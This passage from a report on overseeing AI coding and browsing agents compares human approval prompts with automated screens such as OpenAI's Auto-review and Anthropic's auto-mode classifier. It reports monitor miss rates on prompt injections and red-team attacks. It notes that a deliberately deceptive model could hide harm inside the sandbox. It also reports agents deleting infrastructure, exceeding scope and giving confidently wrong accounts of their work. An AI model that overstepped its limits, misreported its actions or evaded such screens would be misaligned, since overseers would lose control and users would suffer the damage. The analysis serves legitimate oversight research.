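| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task is good evidence for involving people early. The customer wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, so the agent carried out only one. People who checked the actions could not add a step at that stage, and all of them failed the task. Participants could fix the problem only by editing the plan, and few managed to.

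In the alarm task, the plan was already correct and some people made it worse. Editing lowered plan quality in all three tasks that began with a correct plan, and also in the television repair task. People who decide early can therefore do harm as well as prevent it, and counting only the errors they catch would leave out that harm.

The Japan trip needed human involvement after the planning stage. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who checked the agent's actions could correct this, while those who could only edit the plan did no better than the agent alone.

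Averaged over the six tasks, the differences between the groups were too small to be statistically reliable. He and colleagues concluded that involving people in execution helped more consistently than involving them in planning. Involving people in planning also increased their mental load and frustration and made them less confident in the plan.

Much of the trouble was that the flawed plans looked good. In the groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted a flawed plan to produce a correct result, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans did not make people better at telling good plans from bad ones. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine."

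These results probably understate what early involvement can do today. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than current ones. Participants worked on tasks that were not their own and earned a bonus of only five pence for each high-quality plan or correct result. They also had to learn an unusual format, and the flaw in the currency plan was that it broke the format's rule of one action per step. Finally, they edited a finished draft rather than choosing among alternatives, so the experiment tested whether people can repair a machine's plan. The developers in Dhanorkar's study, who helped write their plans and knew their own projects, were better placed to notice what was missing.

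### What happens when the machine also selects the action

Research on older forms of automation bears on the difference between choosing and ratifying. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two co-authors published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. Building on the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues, they counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a function or also took over later functions.

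They measured the relationship with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it worsened with every increase. While the automation worked, performance tended to improve as automation increased, with an average tau of 0.51. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation tended to do worse, with an average tau of −0.34 across the nine studies that measured this. People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased. Human-factors researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

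The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where automation extended from analyzing information to selecting an action, with a tau of 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns. Onnasch and her co-authors suggested that people lose track of what is going on when the machine chooses actions for them. They recommended keeping people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a person's failure to take over from the machine would be a serious concern. By that reasoning, a system that analyzes the options and leaves the choice to a person is safer in a breakdown than one that presents a single choice for approval.

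The figure of −0.90 should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments behind it measured performance after a breakdown. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, tested the claim under more realistic conditions, with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reported that more automation did not worsen the operators' handling of failures, and that their awareness of the situation improved on the measure used. In a separate reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so designers should be wary of using experimental data to predict performance in them.

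Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They pointed out that in the simulator study a valve in the plant failed, while the software assisting the operators kept working. Working software may well help people manage a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself fails. The study also had only eight crews per condition, and the operators' own ratings did show the predicted problem of feeling out of the loop. But Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and called its applicability there an open issue.

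The meta-analysis is indirect evidence about approval gates. When a system breaks down completely, the failure is obvious and the person has to take over. An approver more often faces a system that keeps working but recommends something wrong. Losing track of the situation would plausibly make such errors harder to notice too, but the breakdown results do not measure this.

### When the plan is sound and the execution is not

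The main objection to relying on early approval is that a good plan does not guarantee good actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, calls the underlying problem the "goal-plan-execution gap." It explains that an AI agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and each step can fail in its own way. The agent may misread what the user wants, lose track of context or use a tool wrongly.

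He and colleagues measured the second of these conversions. Of the 717 cases in which the plan received their top rating, 235, about a third, ended with a wrong result. In almost half of these failures, the agent chose the right type of action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the others, it produced no valid action. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only the plan still could not see them.

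Plans also change for good reasons. An agent may find that a file is missing, a hotel is full or a test fails, and a rigid plan would leave it stuck or make it do something senseless. But each change moves the work further from what the person approved.

Approving a plan can weaken oversight if people then stop checking the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers who reviewed finished work often assumed the agent had followed its plan. They judged the output by how good the plan looked, which was much easier to read than the code. "I don't care what it does in between," one developer said. The interviewees rarely watched agents at work, though some knew that an agent's account of its own actions could be confidently wrong. They mostly delegated small tasks, which probably limited the damage. Relying on the plan in this way would be riskier with an agent that works unattended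 for hours.

Checking the actions against the plan in real time is also difficult. Many agents show their written plan on one side of the screen and their actions on the other. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Knowing what to expect still helped participants, who often stopped the agent when it departed from their expectations, for example when it failed to scroll down and read a whole page. In 14 of the 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for a dark pattern when supervising the agent.

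The best reply to the objection is to combine early approval with a few later checks. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen and colleagues have a person preview the plan before anything consequential happens, then confirm individual steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. The person makes the broad choices once and answers far fewer prompts than if every action needed approval.

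Another safeguard is to require a new approval whenever the agent departs from the plan. This works only if someone has defined what counts as a departure and the new request shows everything that has changed. In Grigorev's case, the changes included the state file as well as the command.

He and colleagues propose linking the plan more closely to the agent's actions. An interface could show the predicted action beside each step, so people can see an edit's effect before approving it. The agent could also simulate the whole task first and let a person inspect the plan alongside the simulated result. Terraform's preview is a limited version of this for cloud resources, and it does not rely on the agent's description of its next actions.

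## The view that software should screen actions while people supervise

A preview like Terraform's helps only if someone reads it. Supporters of software screening doubt that people will keep reading when an agent asks for permission dozens of times a day. They want a program to judge routine actions, while people set limits beforehand, interrupt when the work goes wrong and handle exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, sell products that work this way. Much of the evidence comes from these companies, which have a stake in the answer.

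### The case against asking every time

Tired people approve carelessly. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that approval prompts also drive people to switch protection off. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. If the agent keeps stopping to ask for approval, a developer can't leave it running and may switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. Other developers write rules that approve whole classes of commands. A sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had a rule that allowed any command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, such a rule allows almost everything.

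Many Claude Code users have the same habit, so for them the realistic alternative to screening by software is no check at all. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that pre-approved some commands. The company reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had broad rules like the Python one, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Depending on which it is, about half or about a quarter of users had largely disabled the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

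Wu, Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. A phone app asks for a few permissions, but an agent may need many pieces of information to fulfil one request, and nobody can list them all in advance. The researchers asked 205 people what data an assistant could share in various scenarios, then built a model to predict their answers. The full model was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 66.9% without any record of a person's earlier choices. But participants often granted too much access or too little, so a model that predicts their answers well will also repeat some of their mistakes.

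### How the screens decide

OpenAI released Auto-review, its screen for Codex, in April 2026. Codex can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run local commands in the sandbox without approval. It must request approval to do more, such as reach the network or edit a file elsewhere. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the relevant commands and their results, and the exact action the main agent proposes, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It weighs the possible damage against what the user asked for, so it can approve a risky action the user explicitly requested.

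A denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. The main agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex halts the work after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users in July, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode first applies rules. Reading files, searching them and making edits inside the project folder need no check, and the user can inspect and reverse those edits later. Auto mode still applies narrow rules the user has written but ignores broad ones like the Python rule, because they would let the riskiest commands skip screening.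 Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model called the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens actions in two steps. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that errs toward blocking. The model reasons at length only about actions this check flags, mainly to clear false alarms. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

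Auto mode did not exist when Grigorev lost his database. Its default rules now block "terraform destroy" and any Terraform plan that would destroy resources, according to Anthropic's documentation. Unlike a human approver, this kind of rule works even if nobody notices that the state file has changed. But a blocked agent can ask the user for permission, and Grigorev, who found the agent's reasoning logical, might well have given it.

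Cursor screens actions with a small, fast model. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model can open files before deciding, because a command such as "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does.

Screens are quickly replacing prompts as the default. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By mid-November, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although scripted sessions still started in Manual mode. Cursor has made its screen the default for new users. Codex users still have to turn on Auto-review, and OpenAI's permissions guide recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

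### What people still do

Experienced users were already moving in this direction before auto mode existed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analyzed how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

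The figures fit this interpretation but don't prove it. A new user can correct the agent at a permission prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt to make the same correction. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

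The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic advised against requiring approval for every action, because this creates friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic's usage data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, since the company did not measure whether users who interrupted more prevented more harm.

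*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which profiles three of Anthropic's customers for its website, gives examples of actions that people still check themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent comments on other people's code for him, he switches to manual approval and checks each comment before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, verifies every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, including Terraform, as Grigorev's did.

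In practice, however, supervising can involve very little oversight. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Nobody was ready to interrupt it overnight, so his oversight consisted of the limits he had set and his review in the morning.

An agent can also supervise itself to some extent by asking questions. In the February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic described these stops as an important kind of oversight. But according to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so it may weaken a safeguard the company had recommended.

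### Fewer interruptions and the harm that gets through

Automated screening can save human attention. Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

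Three interruptions is far fewer than 720, but these counts, like users' rejection rates, don't measure whether the decisions were right. OpenAI also found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but if those users were approving by reflex, agreeing with them is weak evidence of safety. Cursor's screen blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, compared with about 1% for OpenAI's, but the higher rate doesn't mean it is more accurate.

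OpenAI had to create dangerous cases to estimate detection rates because its ordinary traffic contained too few. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped while trying to be helpful, for example by transferring data it shouldn't or weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections, in which hostile text is placed in a file or web page to take control of the agent. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. Auto-review denied at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of action sequences. This measure is generous because one denial anywhere in a sequence counts as a success.

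Anthropic also tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped in employees' sessions, and the classifier let 17% of them through. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. The two sets contained different kinds of harm, so the gap doesn't come only from the difference between real and synthetic cases. With just 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

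In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concluded that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

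Anthropic says it later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of its successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

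Part of that improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had already studied, so the attacks that Apollo kept back are a better test. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The changes therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

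A low rate of successful attacks can be due more to the agent than to the software screening its actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its own and OpenAI's products with prompt injections. None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% without any screen, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may have come from the sandbox, which Full Access also lacks.

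### What the flagged sessions can show

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It analyzed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, a level that includes deleting rows from a live business database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

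Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the screen may not have caused the gap. Developers may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Kunsman does, in which case those sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual approval were safer. The comparison could also be biased in the other direction if people mostly used auto mode for long, ambitious tasks.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each group cause serious harm. If the safety system flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode. This could happen if, for example, auto mode sessions were longer and so gave the system more opportunities to raise a minor flag.

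The comparison is therefore consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode prevents harm, but can't establish it. To establish it, the company would have to randomly assign willing users to a mode and count the harm in all their sessions. In its controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. That experiment avoided self-selection, but the testers weren't working on their own projects.

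### When the user leaves the limits out

The newest independent test, from November 2026, produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and a similar agent, Qwen Code. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The user means only their own files but doesn't say so, and the agent proposes deleting someone else's too. The screens approved 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked many permitted actions, and the test found no statistically reliable evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from out-of-scope ones.

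The researchers then resubmitted the same actions to the screens, both with the original requests and with versions that added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete.

| Screen | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
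|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Adding one sentence made a large difference because the screens had been missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. Stronger models did not solve this problem. With a more capable OpenAI model, the Codex screen approved 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions, while the usual model approved 77. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tests, Claude Code with the stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23 with the usual one.

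These results support having people set the limits. When the researchers reran the tasks from the start with a sentence added to state the limits, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 attempts. But the benchmark deliberately leaves limits vague, so its miss rates don't represent ordinary work. The researchers also used the answer key to write complete and correct limits, and a busy user might not write them as well.

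The study also found a drawback to Anthropic's decision to withhold command results from the classifier. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. When the researchers ran the same procedure with nine models, stating the limits cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding command results cut it to 2%. Anthropic had found that its classifier did worse on overstepping when it received the agent's messages and command results. The two findings may be compatible, since extra information helps most when the screen is given the limits to check.

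Codex's reviewer, by contrast, sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized, even with the user's limits stated. It did this with 16 of the 84 out-of-scope actions, usually because it judged the damage small or reversible.

### Blind spots and gaps

A screening model adds less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions and the screen misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about one gets through. But if six of the ten come from an error that both models make, all six get through, along with an average of 0.4 of the other four. Detection rates measured on synthetic attacks can fail to reflect these shared errors, because the attacks may not resemble the agent's own mistakes.

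The risk is probably greatest when the two models were trained similarly. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and screen, while Claude Code and Codex each used two models from the same company. Hiding the agent's explanations from the screen, as Anthropic does, should make the screen's judgment more independent, but it doesn't help when the user's request is vague, because both models work from the same words. The user can judge the action better in that case because they know what they meant. But people can also adopt an agent's misunderstanding, as Grigorev did when he accepted the agent's reason for the destroy command.

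A screen also can't stop actions that never reach it. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of actions took place inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Claude Code's classifier also skips edits within the project folder. Most of these actions are easy to reverse, but a flawed edit can do damage weeks later, once the code is in use. Someone therefore still has to review the finished change. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review is not a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could keep its harmful actions inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look harmless.

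Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI does not expect this kind of screening system to provide firm guarantees. Fixed rules are more predictable. Claude Code enforces a user's rules against particular commands in every mode, and Nuro's engineers use such rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything inside it. But a fixed rule covers only dangers that someone foresaw and that a program can recognize from the command. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. However, people who leave routine checks to software may get less practice at judging those actions.

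## Do people notice a bad action when asked to approve or review it?

All three views rely at some point on a person recognizing a bad action when they see it. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how often people do this, some when an AI agent asked for permission and others after it handed over finished work. In the main experiments, people caught between about one in seven and three in five of the bad cases.

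### Why approvers miss errors

People stop checking a system's work after a run of correct outputs. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools before running an experiment. One said they checked a system's work at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist. Soldiers and clinicians who work with automated advice are also prone to this over-reliance, known as automation bias.

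Approvers also have other things to do. Permission prompts usually arrive in the middle of a project, and users may turn to something else while an agent works for 20 minutes. One of the 12 interviewees scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people monitored automation less closely when busy with other tasks. In its survey of 203 developers, 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

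A third cause is that people searching for something rare are more likely to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This would affect even approvers who were rested and had nothing else to do. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in pictures. When half the pictures contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, but when 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The usual explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner, so they inspect less of each picture before answering that it contains no target.

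The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session. Airport screeners are susceptible too, and most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Some misses in laboratory studies happen because a person sees the target but answers too fast, and people often catch these mistakes if they can correct their last answer.

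The low-prevalence effect predicts that approvers will catch a smaller share of dangerous requests as agents improve and such requests become rarer. If the miss rates from 2005 applied to approvals, 3.5 bad requests in every 100 would get through when half were bad, but only 0.3 when 1% were, so a safer agent would still do less harm overall. The number of bad requests the approver stopped would fall much more sharply, from 46.5 per 100 to 0.7. The comparison probably suits long code changes and activity logs better than permission prompts, which are often a single line and give the approver less to search than an X-ray does.

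### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

The largest test of permission prompts is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

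Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers refused only six that it let through. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but it also fits the low-prevalence effect, because a tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has learned that danger is rare. A rest might help with fatigue but would do little for the low-prevalence effect. The decline could also reflect differences between testers, since each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing depended on how far a tester had got, the late group may have contained more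 people who click quickly.

The decline, whatever its cause, accounts for few of the misses, because most testers were approving commands without much scrutiny before they had time to tire. If every tester had done as well as those at the start of a session, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, compared with the actual 86%.

The setting may have made the testers less careful than developers are at work. The code wasn't theirs, and they stood to lose nothing if a command destroyed it. A tester who noticed the danger might have reasoned that an environment built for a study is disposable, and approved the command to get on with the task. Grigorev had stopped his first run because he knew his own project, and the testers lacked that knowledge. Motivation matters in visual search too. The study of motivation and false feedback found that people with more intrinsic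 motivation showed a smaller low-prevalence effect.

Other features of the experiment should have made the testers more careful. They knew they were being evaluated, the command was clearly dangerous, and they had not spent months approving the same agent's harmless requests. It is hard to tell which influences were stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own projects. Auto mode also had an advantage over the testers, because Anthropic designed its classifier to look for dangerous commands, while the testers believed their job was to code.

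In a smaller independent experiment, people with no technical background did much better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's goals, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny each action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

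These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, possibly because the prompts described each action in plain language, answering them was the whole task, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Some of their approvals were also hardly errors. For example, 30 of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. The group blocked about 68% of the other bad actions.

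Yan's other two groups make it doubtful that rarity or the number of prompts explains most of the gap. In one, an AI model allowed the eight most routine actions and sent people the other ten, seven of which were bad. People blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who answered all 18 requests. In the other group, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action, such as spending money. They mostly chose "ask" and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved two-thirds of the bad actions that reached them. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, neither group's results suggest that people who see fewer prompts examine each one more closely.

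### Defects in finished work

Someone who reviews finished work can take longer and run tests. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the check. Participants had to pass the check before handing in their work, and the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions.

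Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39% (one attempt had no usable result). The rate ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest, so 39% describes this set of errors, not programmers in general. Participants readily identified the visible defects, but there is no comparable detection rate for them because the failed check pointed to the fault and nobody could finish without passing it.

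Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had missed the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident. People who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

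Nearly all participants did some checking of their own. The researchers tracked how far each attempt got, first in a round of three tasks and then in a second round after participants had seen their results.

| Step reached in tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
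| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

The biggest loss came between the first two steps. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its own code, and neither was likely to reveal the problem. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code left out the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, because the total would not have been zero. Testing a cancelled charge was also relevant to the task, but the result would have been correct. In five attempts, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

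From one round to the next, participants did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Learning that they had missed something probably helped, although practice with the tasks may have contributed. Seeing a failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the group with the task in between, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

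Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The extra time includes the repair itself, so a longer review would not necessarily have caught the rest. The tasks were also exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason.

### Clearer displays and false confidence

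If reviewers check the wrong places, a better display might direct them to the right ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft that lists its steps with explanations and screenshots.

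In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with the ordinary display. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. In another task, a user read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held only two.

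The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The three summaries were used for different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed that process most prominently while hiding mistakes inside individual steps.

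For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist, with links from each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the new display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful improvement.

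The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections, since participants rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. Among participants who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence in it rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale.

This is partly because the researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark. The checklist made the agent's claims faster to find but no more reliable. With only 12 participants, the estimates are rough, and the data are compatible with no gain in speed. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit that the display would have for someone in a hurry.

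### What records of code review reveal

Open-source projects keep public records of what reviewers do outside the laboratory. A coding agent usually submits its change to such a project as a pull request, which the project's developers can discuss, alter, reject or merge. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 of these requests from popular projects, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Developers had merged 6,179 and rejected 3,620. The researchers read 717 of the 9,799 closely.

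In 79.1% of the merged requests studied, there was no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. Reviewers had asked for or made changes in 15.4%, and the record was unclear in the rest. Among the rejected requests, 35.7% had visible evidence of a fault in the agent's work, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no recorded reason.

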